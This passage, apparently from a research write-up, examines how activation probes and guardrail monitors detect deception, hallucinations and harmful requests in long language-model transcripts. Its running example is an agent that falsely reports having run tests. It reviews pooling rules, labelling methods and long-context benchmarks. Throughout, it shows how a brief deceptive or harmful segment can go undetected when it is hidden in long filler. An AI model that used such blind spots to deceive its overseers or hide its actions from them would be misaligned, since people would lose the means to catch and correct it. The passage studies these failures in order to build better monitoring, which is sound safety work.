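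The contrastive term may also work poorly for brief segments. Its best setting treated the top 30% of tokens as key. In the running example, that would be 3,000 tokens, at most 40 of them from the false report, so the loss would pull thousands of honest tokens towards the deceptive ones.

### Capacity and transfer to longer texts

An attention probe can represent a rule that finds a brief segment in a million tokens. The rule requires a logit gap of about 10, and a finite gap is always enough because language models have a maximum input length. This does not show that training will produce such a gap.

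Suppose the probe trains on 200-token texts that each contain a 40-token false report. A gap of 5 gives the report 97.4% of the weight. Increasing the gap to 10 would raise this to 99.98%, which hardly changes the score or the loss, so training does little to widen the gap further. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also discourages a wider gap. The resulting probe can perform very well on short texts but give the same report only 0.6% of the weight in a million-token text. A gap of 10 learned on long texts would also work on short ones.

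Experiments on attention inside language models show the same difference between texts that match the training length and longer ones. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) multiplied attention logits by log n and measured translation quality. The scaling had no significant effect when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it improved quality significantly when the model was trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

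Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks in very long ones, while probes of the same design trained on long prompts did well. They conclude that attention probes have enough capacity but generalise poorly from short prompts to long ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

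Long training texts also make it harder for the probe to start learning. EleutherAI initialises the query at zero, so every token starts with equal weight. In a 10,000-token transcript, the false report would start with 0.4% of the weight, and small changes to its logits would barely affect the loss.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found results consistent with this difficulty when it compared single-head attention with mean pooling for predicting a safety classifier's verdicts on model responses. Attention was consistently worse until the researchers balanced the two classes in training. It then came close to mean pooling on short responses but remained substantially worse on long ones, even with stronger weight decay. The paper suggests that an attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to classify them,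 and that rare evidence creates little training pressure to learn which tokens matter.

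## Learning token scores from transcript labels

A probe usually has to learn its token scores from transcript labels, and the training rule determines which tokens each label affects. When the payment program's transcript is labelled deceptive, one rule raises the scores of all 10,000 tokens, while another raises the score of a single token, which may not be in the false report.

### Which tokens a label changes

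Training changes the weight vector w in small steps that reduce the loss. The *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each token's score, shows which tokens drive a step. If S is the transcript score and p = sigmoid(S), the logistic loss gives

∂loss/∂s_j = (p − y) · ∂S/∂s_j

The factor p − y is the same for every token in a transcript. It is below zero when the transcript is labelled positive, so training raises the token scores, and above zero when the transcript is ordinary, so training lowers them. The pooling rule determines the other factor. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) uses this decomposition to compare ways of locating sounds in recordings whose labels name the sounds but not their times.

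The table shows how strongly one gradient step pushes up the scores of three tokens from a positive transcript, which start at 2, 1 and 0. The softmax rule here computes the transcript score S as an average of the token scores s_j, with weights a_j proportional to exp(s_j), so ∂S/∂s_j = a_j(1 + s_j − S).

| Training rule | Transcript score | Push on token scoring 2 | Push on token scoring 1 | Push on token scoring 0 |
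|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied label | none | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Softmax-weighted score | 1.58 | 0.163 | 0.018 | −0.009 |
| Maximum | 2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the transcript's label to every token gives each token its own loss, with the largest gradients on the scores furthest from the label. In a deceptive transcript, these are the tokens the probe scores as most clearly honest. Using the mean score spreads the gradient equally across all tokens, while using the maximum applies it only to the highest-scoring token. The softmax rule concentrates on raising the highest score and slightly lowers the lowest, which is desirable if the highest-scoring token really is the deceptive one.

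On an ordinary transcript the signs reverse, so the maximum pushes the top token down by 0.881 and does not push the other two. This wastes information, because under the standard assumption every token of an ordinary transcript is a reliable negative example, but the maximum uses only one per step, even when the transcript has 10,000 tokens.

Wang and colleagues identified a further problem with attention probes. Training changes the attention weights as well as the token scores, so on an ordinary transcript it can reduce the loss by moving weight away from high-scoring tokens instead of lowering their scores. If the three tokens start with equal weights, the step lowers the attention logit of the token scoring 2 by 0.244 and raises that of the token scoring 0 by the same amount. The transcript score comes out right, but an ordinary token may keep a high score that should not be treated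 as evidence of harm or deception.

### Why copied labels favour the wrong clue

A probe can learn from copied labels even though they are wrong for 99.6% of the tokens in the running example. Suppose half the training transcripts are ordinary and half contain a 40-token false report, and all are 10,000 tokens long. An honest token has a copied label of 1 about half the time, so the ideal probe would give it a probability of about 0.5. A token from a false report always has a label of 1, so the ideal probe would still rank these tokens highest.

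A probe that recognised every false token perfectly would lower the average loss per token by only 0.0014. Now suppose that half of all honest tokens come from failed debugging, and that 55% of these debugging tokens are in deceptive runs, compared with 45% of the other honest tokens. A probe that recognised only debugging would give the two groups probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, lowering the loss by 0.0050, over three times as much. Training would therefore favour debugging, a weak clue spread across the whole run, over the false tokens, a strong clue found in only 40 tokens.

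### Why the maximum is hard to train

Unlike the mean, the maximum doesn't favor widespread clues, but its training signal is poor at first. Before training, the scores are unrelated to deception, so the highest-scoring token has only a 0.4% chance of being in the false report. The report also receives 0.4% of the gradient under the mean, so on average its tokens provide an equally weak training signal under both rules. The maximum's gradient is much noisier, though, because it comes from one token per transcript instead of an average over 10,000.

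Ordinary transcripts help correct tokens that were scored too high. If the top token in a deceptive run is the word "bypass" in an honest comment, training raises its score, but similar words will often be the top tokens in ordinary runs, where training lowers their scores again. Only tokens that are more common in deceptive runs keep their higher scores. As the false tokens' scores rise, they become the maximum more often and receive more of the gradient, while under the mean their share stays at 0.4%. But the top token can change from one step to the next, which makes training unstable, and training can reinforce the wrong tokens for some time if the initial scores happen to favor them.

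Once one word reliably gives a positive transcript a high score, the other tokens in its harmful passage receive no gradient. This could produce a probe that classifies transcripts well but has the dependence on keywords that He and colleagues criticise.

Pooling the activations before scoring spreads the gradient to more tokens. The detector in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* takes a separate maximum for each learned feature, so one label can change the representations of as many tokens as there are features.

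### Starting with every token and ending with the maximum

One response is to begin training with a rule that gives every token a training signal and move gradually to the maximum. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in January 2025. Their output classifier reads a reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply at any token. The classifier is a fine-tuned language model with a linear scoring layer, so training changes the activations as well as the scoring weights.

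The classifier must predict the full reply's label from each partial reply. Its loss is the sum of the ordinary classification losses at all positions and a term that preserves the model's ability to predict text. Sharma and colleagues considered two predictions for position t. The first is the current token's probability, σ(z_t), where z_t is its score. Using it amounts to copying the reply's label to every token, and training is stable because every position has its own gradient. The second is the cumulative maximum, the highest probability so far, which matches how the system operates because it can't undo a decision to stop. They report that the cumulative maximum performs better but can make training unstable.

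Their solution combines the two:

p_t = (1 − ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·max_{i≤t} σ(z_i)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Unlike a single maximum per transcript, the cumulative maximum produces a loss term at every token. If three successive tokens score 1, 2 and 0, the highest scores so far are 1, 2 and 2. The first token contributes to one loss term, the second to two, and the third to none. In the running example, the false report begins about halfway through the transcript, so roughly 5,000 loss terms come before it. Each of these terms pushes up the score of the highest-scoring honest token so far. The cumulative maximum reduces the number of wrongly labelled tokens that affect training, but a large share of the gradient still goes to them.

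The training data included automatically generated attacks with long contexts, but the main results don't report short and long replies separately. They also measure whole systems, which usually include an input classifier, so we can't tell how much gradually changing the rule contributed.

### A smoothed and weighted loss

Cunningham and colleagues replaced this procedure in 2026, when they trained linear probes for Anthropic's next system. They first average the token scores over the last M tokens:

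z̄_t = (1/M) Σ_{k=0}^{M−1} z_{t−k}

They then compute a classification loss for each of these averages and weight the losses by how harmful the probe considers each position:

loss = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_i exp(z̄_i/τ)

BCE is the logistic loss used throughout. Cunningham and colleagues set M to 16 and τ to 1. A small τ would concentrate the loss on the highest-scoring positions, and a very large τ would weight all positions almost equally. The softmax weights here apply to separate losses, whereas the probes of McKenzie and colleagues use softmax weights to combine scores into one prediction.

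Softmax weighting is meant to help when two conversations open with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. With equal weights, the opening is labelled 1 in one conversation and 0 in the other, so training pushes its predicted probability towards 0.5. With softmax weights, the opening gets little weight in the harmful conversation because later positions score higher. In the harmless conversation, a confident false alarm at any position would get a large weight, which suits a system where one flag can block the rest of a reply. Cunningham and colleagues considered weighting by the absolute value of the score, but that would penalise the probe for correctly and confidently classifying the opening as harmless.

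Without the smoothing, this loss would push the scores of the three example tokens up by 0.144, 0.044 and 0.003 in a positive transcript, including the effect of each score on the weights. It would push a clearly negative score further down, so it can reinforce a correct negative score on honest text even when the transcript label is positive.

Smoothing makes each loss depend on a run of 16 tokens and splits the gradient equally among them, so one odd token has less influence. But a three-token lie will always share its gradient with at least 13 neighbouring tokens, and training pushes their scores toward the same label.

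The weighting also works less well on longer transcripts, for the same reason that softmax attention dilutes. In the running example, the windows that overlap the false report would get about 15% of the total weight, far more than their share of the text, but the other 85% would still fall on honest windows with the wrong label. If training widened the gap between false and honest scores from 4 to 8, the report's share would rise to about 89%. Scaling up w widens this gap, so once training has found the right direction, it can shift more of the weight onto the false report. Before then, the weights are nearly equal, and the loss behaves much like the loss with copied labels.

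For the main experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They used probabilities from a larger classifier as labels, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these people. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats.

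With smoothing, weighting and all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting raised that rate, and removing both raised it the most. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum, with or without the earlier system's gradual transition. A window of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

Probes in these tests processed exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens, but the results combine all lengths and don't show how much of each exchange was harmful. A successful attack usually needs a detailed answer, which can fill much of a reply. The ablations are therefore good evidence that the loss works on this kind of attack, but much weaker evidence that a probe trained with it would learn from a single false sentence in 20,000 tokens.

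### Choosing the highest-scoring tokens

HaMI, the hallucination detector that Niu and colleagues developed, spreads the gradient over a few tokens. For each answer, a small neural network scores every token, and training uses only the k highest scores:

loss = 1 − (average of top k in a wrong answer) + (average of top k in a right answer)

Niu and colleagues add a smoothness term, (s_j − s_{j−1})², to this loss. For an answer of l tokens, k is 10% of l, rounded down, plus one. Each training step raises the k highest token scores in a wrong answer and lowers them in a right one. Those k tokens share the main term's gradient equally, and only the smoothness term affects the others.

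Setting k as a percentage matters little for the answers Niu and colleagues used, which averaged between 10 and 17.5 tokens, so k was usually 2. In the running example, k would be 1,001. Even if the network had already found all 40 false tokens, 96% of the tokens whose scores it raised would be honest. A fixed k would avoid this, but the trainer would have to guess a suitable number.

Niu and colleagues compared this selection with training on a fixed token, using Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo on two question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The results below are averages of the four AUROCs.

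| Tokens used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| First | 0.817 |
| Second to last | 0.828 |
| Last | 0.848 |
| Selected by HaMI | 0.866 |

The gain over the last token is small. HaMI also multiplies each activation by a factor that depends on how consistently the model answers when asked the same question several times. Removing this factor lowers HaMI's average to 0.833, so repeated sampling contributes more than token selection. Repeated sampling also requires several extra generations per question.

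There is little evidence for Niu and colleagues' suggestion that HaMI's token selection becomes more effective as answers get longer. HaMI's lead over using the last token was 0.7 points for answers averaging 10 tokens, 3.0 at 13.5, 1.2 at 15 and 2.2 at 17.5, and these cases also differ in model and dataset. We can infer little from these results about a transcript a thousand times longer.

### Choosing tokens, then training again

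Another approach uses the transcript labels to guess token labels, then trains an ordinary probe on the guesses. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a three-stage version, sparse-aware multiple-instance learning (sAwMIL), to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, false or neither.

1. They train Bunescu and Mooney's support vector machine for sparse bags, with each statement as a bag of token activations.
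2. They score every token in all the positive bags. Tokens in the top fraction η become positive if they are also in the final part of their statement, where its truth is settled. All other tokens become negative.
3. They forget the bags and train an ordinary support vector machine on the new token labels.

For transcripts, the second stage has an advantage over HaMI's rule because it doesn't assume that every transcript has the same fraction of positive tokens. The cut-off applies to all positive bags together, so one transcript can contribute 500 positive tokens and another only 5. The trainer still has to guess the overall fraction, though, and a transcript with weak evidence may end up with no positive tokens. The third stage can also repeat the mistakes of the first. For example, if the first machine has learned to detect failed debugging, the new labels will mark debugging as deception.

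Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate sAwMIL probes for true, false and neither, and combined their outputs. They tested them on 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. A last-token probe, which was a support vector machine trained only on last tokens, did about as well as sAwMIL when both were tested on last tokens. When the test instead took the class with the highest score at any token in the statement, the last-token probe did worse, while sAwMIL did about the same. sAwMIL also did better than the last-token probe on subjects outside the training data.

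The drop occurs because a last-token probe is not trained on mid-sentence activations, so nothing in its training discourages a high score on "the" or "city". A monitor that takes the maximum score over a transcript applies the probe to thousands of such tokens. This may be the strongest practical argument for training on all positions, even when the final token contains enough information to classify a statement.

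Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added each probe's direction to the models' activations and measured how much more this affected the correct next words than random ones. Relative to the noise in the measurements, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for a simple probe that uses the difference between the average last-token activations of true and false statements. But another last-token probe, which models truth and negation separately, reached 0.411, so a probe can find a direction that influences the model's output without choosing tokens. sAwMIL also includes a calibration step that the last-token support vector machine lacks, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of choosing tokens.

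All the tests used single short statements, so they don't show how well the method would work on long texts.

### Buying token labels

A developer can avoid this guesswork by collecting token labels. *Try training token-level probes*, a write-up of a short research sprint, shows that this may take little data in an easy case. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate roughly 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. One incorrect answer, for example, described London as the capital of France and placed it on the Seine. Claude 3.5 Haiku then marked the exact tokens that made the incorrect answers false.

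When labelling about 150 answers, Haiku left out tokens in around 10% and marked nothing as false in around 30%. The author discarded these and kept about 100. Every token in a correct answer was automatically labelled 0.

The author trained logistic-regression probes on layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, in four ways. Probes trained on average activations and on last tokens did about equally well at classifying answers. The probe trained by copying the answer's label to every token did badly, as one would expect, since the early tokens are the same whether or not the answer is false. The probe trained on token labels mostly scored the false words high and the rest low. The probe trained on average activations was much less precise, and its highest-scoring token was often the same in the correct and incorrect versions of an answer.

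More surprisingly, the probe trained on token labels also classified whole statements better than the averaging probe, although it learned from 114 statements and the averaging probe from more than 600. Each labelled statement supplies a label for every token, which may make up for the smaller number of statements. But the two probes had different test sets, and the regularisation strength was chosen using the test data. The comparison also left out attention probes and probes trained on their maximum score, which might have done better than the averaging probe. In a quick trial on differently worded statements, the token-label probe only partly worked. The experiment used one-sentence answers, so it didn't test performance on long texts.

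The author adds that some labels mark a token before any probe could detect the error. In "The human heart has two chambers", an annotator may mark "two", but the error only becomes detectable at "chambers".

### Labelling invented facts in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The researchers looked for invented entities, their term for names, dates, quotations of sources and similar details. They prompted models to write detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet extract each entity, search the web for it and label it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. They counted the last two as hallucinated. They discarded any extracted text that didn't match the answer exactly, because Claude sometimes invented passages too.

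Labelling one answer cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds. The researchers trained on about 22,000 long answers, which would cost about $15,400 to label at this price. Labelling the 163,016 transcripts of Hollinsworth and colleagues at the same price would cost about $114,000. Many agent runs are far longer than these answers.

The labels are also noisy. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the annotator found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted. These errors affect both training and test results, because the same annotator labelled the long answers used for testing.

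Even a labelled entity can be longer than its error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine a loss on every token with a loss on the highest score in each entity:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ_i c_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_e BCE(y_e, max_{i∈e} p_i)

Here p_i is the probability for token i, y_i is its label, and y_e is the label of entity e. Tokens inside an entity have c_i = 10 and all others have c_i = 1, because ordinary tokens are much more common. As in Anthropic's 2025 system, ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The second term requires only one high-scoring token in a hallucinated entity, but low scores on every token in a supported one.

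This is multiple-instance learning again, but the bags are very small, so even inexact token labels remove most of the difficulty. The median entity has 5 tokens, and 90% have at most 13. An untrained probe has a 20% chance of giving its highest score to the one wrong token in a five-token entity, compared with a 0.4% chance of giving it to a token in the 40-token report in a 10,000-token transcript.

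On held-out long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe distinguished hallucinated entities from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.867. Semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.714. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the probe detected 64.5% of the hallucinated entities. Training LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers, along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.905 and the detection rate to 72.3%, but this changes the model being monitored.

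Obeso and colleagues didn't train a probe on whole-answer labels for comparison, so these figures don't measure how much the token labels contributed. They compared training on short answers, which are far cheaper to label, with training on long ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

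The main tests also don't match how a monitor would be used. They score only the entities that the annotator extracted, and the loss ignores all other tokens once ω reaches 1. The probe could therefore give a high score to an ordinary word between two entities without being penalized in the tests or the last part of training. In a monitor that takes the maximum score over an answer, that word would raise a false alarm.

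Two other tests do use every token. In the first, the linear probe's highest score anywhere in the 70-billion-parameter model's solution to a mathematics problem predicted whether the final answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.864. In the second, a LoRA probe stopped the same model whenever it assigned any token a probability above 0.5. The model's accuracy on the factual questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. As a result, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 21% to about 10%.

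Developers can reduce labelling work by reusing labels from one model's transcripts to train a probe on another. A probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. This is plausible for factual claims, which are true or false whichever model writes them. Labels for deception may not transfer as well, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the particular model believed and did.

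### Cheaper ways to mark tokens

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a paper on stopping harmful replies as a model writes them, compares three automatic ways to label tokens. The first marks tokens whose probability differs by at least 0.5 between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version. The second has GPT-4o-mini delete words until the reply is harmless, then marks the deleted words. The third, which was the simplest and worked best, marks all the content words in a harmful reply and leaves out function words such as "the" and "of".

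This is close to copying the reply's label to every token, and it probably works because a harmful reply is often harmful throughout. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) is more selective, combining a token loss that focuses on hard examples, a softened version of the entity-level rule, and a penalty that keeps most scores low.

For the payment program, marking content words would label thousands of honest words about files, functions and invoices as deceptive. A web search wouldn't help either, because only the agent's log shows that the agent never ran the tests.

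## Tests that hide a short request in a long input

The calculations so far predict that averaging scores over a long transcript will miss a brief segment, and that taking the maximum will find it but raise more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tested real probes by hiding short requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were almost entirely ordinary code.

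### A harmful request in 900,000 tokens of code

The probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short everyday prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. It contained no long prompts, though the researchers trained one attention probe on long prompts for comparison. They chose each probe's threshold using short prompts.

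Kramár and colleagues built long benign prompts from real users' coding questions. For each question, they had Gemini recall several related GitHub repositories, then added the code before or after the question until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. If the harmful request has 100 tokens, the positive fraction is about 0.01%, compared with 0.4% in the running example.

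The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed and the share of everyday prompts that it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
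| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax in training and testing | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The long benign prompts reuse questions from the short benign test set, so those two columns differ mainly in the added code. The long attacks use different requests from the short ones, which makes the comparison of missed attacks less exact.

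### Why the errors differ

The averaging probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long benign prompts, so the harmful request made almost no difference to how often it flagged a prompt. This is the expected effect of dilution. If harmful tokens score 4 higher than ordinary ones, as in the running example, a 100-token request would raise the mean of 900,000 scores by less than 0.0005.

For the probe in the second row, Kramár and colleagues also trained with the mean, but at test time they took the highest value of an exponential moving average of the token scores. The share of long attacks missed fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, while false alarms rose to 13.55%. The drop in missed attacks shows that the evidence was present in the token scores.

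Learned attention helped much less. To give a 100-token request half the weight in a 900,000-token prompt, an attention probe needs a logit gap of about 9.1, and training on short prompts does little to teach it one. When Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax, they write that attention's softmax weighting causes "overtriggering on long contexts", a term they use for false alarms. In their results, the attention probe had the opposite problem: it flagged no long benign prompts and missed 87.88% of the attacks. They also write in the same passage that MultiMax prevents dilution, which fits the results, so "overtriggering" may be a slip.

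The attention probe raised no false alarms, so its threshold, which was set on short text, may have been much too high for long text. A lower threshold might have caught more attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate. An AUROC for the long prompts would show how well the probe ranks attacks above harmless prompts, but Kramár and colleagues give only error rates at the chosen threshold.

Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.34% but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling attention probe's miss rate was nearly as low after training only on short prompts. Its ten-token windows keep the surrounding code from diluting the request.

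The rolling probe's false-alarm rate of 1.23% is surprisingly low. Suppose the short benign prompts averaged 1,000 tokens. If every stretch of 1,000 tokens independently had a 0.7% chance of a false alarm, a 900,000-token prompt would have a 99.8% chance of at least one. Windows that exceed the threshold must be concentrated in a few prompts, or be much rarer in repository code than in users' questions. Either way, the result may not carry over to filler that resembles attacks, such as security tools or incident reports.

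MultiMax gave more false alarms because it adds up maxima from different parts of the prompt, so a benign prompt can cross the threshold even when no single passage looks harmful. The 20-head version flagged 82% of long benign prompts, and the standard version flagged 7.76%.

In the table, the probe that trained with attention and switched to MultiMax for testing did even worse, flagging 43.97%. MultiMax discards the attention weights, so harmless tokens that had high scores but little weight now count. The mismatch also appears on inputs that aren't extremely long. This probe flagged 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 3.28% for the same kind of probe that kept its attention weights.

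The code may be partly responsible for the high scores of some "caught" attacks. A probe that flags 43.97% of benign prompts with added repositories would probably also flag many attack prompts without the harmful request. The filler can also produce high scores in some of MultiMax's heads while the request produces them in the others. This may help explain why MultiMax missed fewer long attacks (0.4%) than short ones (15.31%), though the long attacks may also have been easier to detect. One could measure the code's effect by replacing each harmful request with a harmless one, keeping the code, and counting how many prompts the probe still flags.

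### One error score, 100 seeds

Kramár and colleagues rank the detectors by a weighted error across nine test sets. The following formula closely reproduces their published totals:

error = (50A + 5M + 2H) / 57

A is the average false-positive rate on short and long everyday prompts. M is the average miss rate over five kinds of attack, and H is the average false-positive rate on two sets of harmless security requests. Long attacks make up a fifth of M, while long everyday prompts make up half of A. A one-point rise in the false-positive rate on long everyday prompts therefore adds 25 times as much to the error as a one-point rise in the miss rate on long attacks.

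As a result, the attention probe has a lower weighted error than MultiMax (3.53% versus 5.35%), even though it misses nearly nine in ten long attacks. The selected probe has an error of 2.64%, and the attention probe trained on long prompts has an error of 2.38%. A developer mainly worried about attacks hidden in long inputs would rank these probes differently.

The weights also determine the thresholds. In an earlier version of the comparison, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favours stricter thresholds:

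| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Attention | 92.21% | 0.00% |
| Rolling attention | 9.96% | 0.37% |
| MultiMax in training and testing | 3.90% | 3.33% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 2.16% | 3.82% |

With a new threshold, the fully trained MultiMax probe's false alarms fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, and it missed only 2.16% of attacks. Its failure in the main comparison was therefore largely due to a threshold poorly suited to long text. The rolling probe still has the better balance. At its original threshold, it missed fewer attacks than MultiMax did at the new one and raised about a third as many false alarms.

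Results also depend on the seed, which sets the random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on the validation data. For MultiMax, the weighted error was 7.6% for the median seed, 5.4% for the chosen one and 2.9% for the best, so choosing on short prompts found a probe that was better than the median but not the best. For the rolling probe, the corresponding errors were 2.7%, 2.6% and 2.2%.

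The researchers repeatedly resampled the seeds to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the whole selection. The rolling probe beat ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of cases and the linear probes in all of them. It was about even with its closest competitors, beating a version of itself that uses MultiMax at test time in 48% of cases and the best design from AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with a language model, in 51%.

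AlphaEvolve's probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long benign prompts. The search independently found a rule that pools by maximum and minimum. The final probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search scored candidate designs partly on long ones, so the probe's success is weaker evidence that a design chosen without any long data would work.

Resampling seeds doesn't account for the size of the test set. The percentages in nearly all rows fit a test set of 231 long attacks and 812 long benign prompts, so the selected probe missed 7 attacks and raised 10 false alarms. Even a probe that missed none of 231 independent attacks could have a true miss rate of about 1.3%. The figures for the attention probe trained on long prompts don't fit these totals, so Kramár and colleagues may have tested it on a different set.

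The long benign prompts also include no requests that resemble attacks. In short text, the selected probe flagged such requests almost ten times as often as everyday requests. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the probe would flag a security engineer's request to review a large uploaded codebase for vulnerabilities.

### Falling share or growing length

In every long prompt that Kramár and colleagues used, the text was very long and the request was a tiny share of it. Either could make detection harder. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tried to separate the two effects with a benchmark, SafetyNIAH, short for "safety needle in a haystack". They tested 15 guardrails, which are language models trained to read a text and label it safe or unsafe, but no activation probes.

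The main condition, Benign-Fill, placed one labelled text from existing safety benchmarks inside Wikipedia passages, at lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. The comparison condition, Needle-Repeat, copied an unsafe text until it filled the same length, so the share of unsafe text stayed at 100% as the length grew.

| Condition | Caught at 250 words | Caught at 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Benign-Fill | 76.04% | 25.10% |
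| Needle-Repeat | 85.41% | 67.50% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the falling share. That is plausible, but Needle-Repeat could understate what length does to a single passage. Repeating a harmful text a hundred times gives the guardrail a hundred chances to detect it, at positions throughout the input. The guardrail might also flag repetition itself, and Chen and colleagues had no condition with repeated safe text to rule this out.

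The researchers also ran an experiment without repetition. Six guardrails caught 47.8% of unsafe texts of 8,000 words or more. When the researchers hid the filler from the models' attention, the figure rose to 70.2%. When they instead left an equal amount of filler visible without the harmful passage, it fell to 24.0%. The filler therefore caused many of the missed detections.

In these models, the final token's attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the texts grew from 250 to 32,000 words. The texts became 128 times as long, so attention fell much more slowly than the passage's share of the text. A trained attention probe also slows dilution without stopping it, but the models do this over many layers and heads that a probe doesn't have.

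Chen and colleagues also tried splitting the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and calling the whole text unsafe if any chunk is. This is maximum pooling over chunks. In a version that adapts the chunk size to the text's length, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.65 to 0.82, but the share of safe texts wrongly flagged also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave language models a harder task. They mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences with harmless ones, numbered them all, and had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters list the numbers of the harmful sentences. The main tests used inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and some used up to 30,000. Again, the models read the text directly, without a probe.

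Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall (the share of harmful sentences found) and precision (the share of listed sentences that were harmful). The fall in precision is weak evidence of dilution, because it would happen even if a model judged every sentence separately. A model that lists 90% of harmful sentences and 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% on an input with ten of each, but 32% on an input with ten harmful and 190 harmless sentences. Its recall is 90% on both inputs, so the fall in recall is better evidence of dilution.

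In a separate experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the total length constant and varied the share of harmful text. Recall rose with that share, so length alone can't explain the losses. The models also tended to list about the right number of harmful sentences even when they chose the wrong ones, so a detector can estimate how much harm a text contains without locating it.

The lowest harmful share in this study's main settings was 5%. That is over ten times the positive fraction in the running example and about 500 times the fraction for a 100-token request in Kramár and colleagues' prompts. Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* tested far greater lengths and found that frontier language models also overlook dangerous actions by coding agents more often as transcripts grow.

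None of these results shows how a particular probe will behave. A text classifier has to write or choose a verdict after reading everything, while a rolling-window probe can score each passage as it goes. Text classifiers also differ from one another. In *LongGuard*, the detection rate fell from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard but from 86% to almost zero for WildGuard, which also failed to produce a readable verdict on many of the longest texts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) put the key information midway through agent runs of 2 to 64 turns, and found that two of seven monitors went from near-perfect to barely better than chance, while the average across all seven declined smoothly and didn't match any individual monitor.

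### What a decisive probe test would vary

A test for probes would have to separate the effects of segment length, total length and positive fraction. These can't all vary independently, because the positive fraction is m/n for a segment of m tokens in a transcript of n tokens. The test can still separate their effects by pairing each of several segment lengths with each of several total lengths, then comparing cases that share one of the three values.

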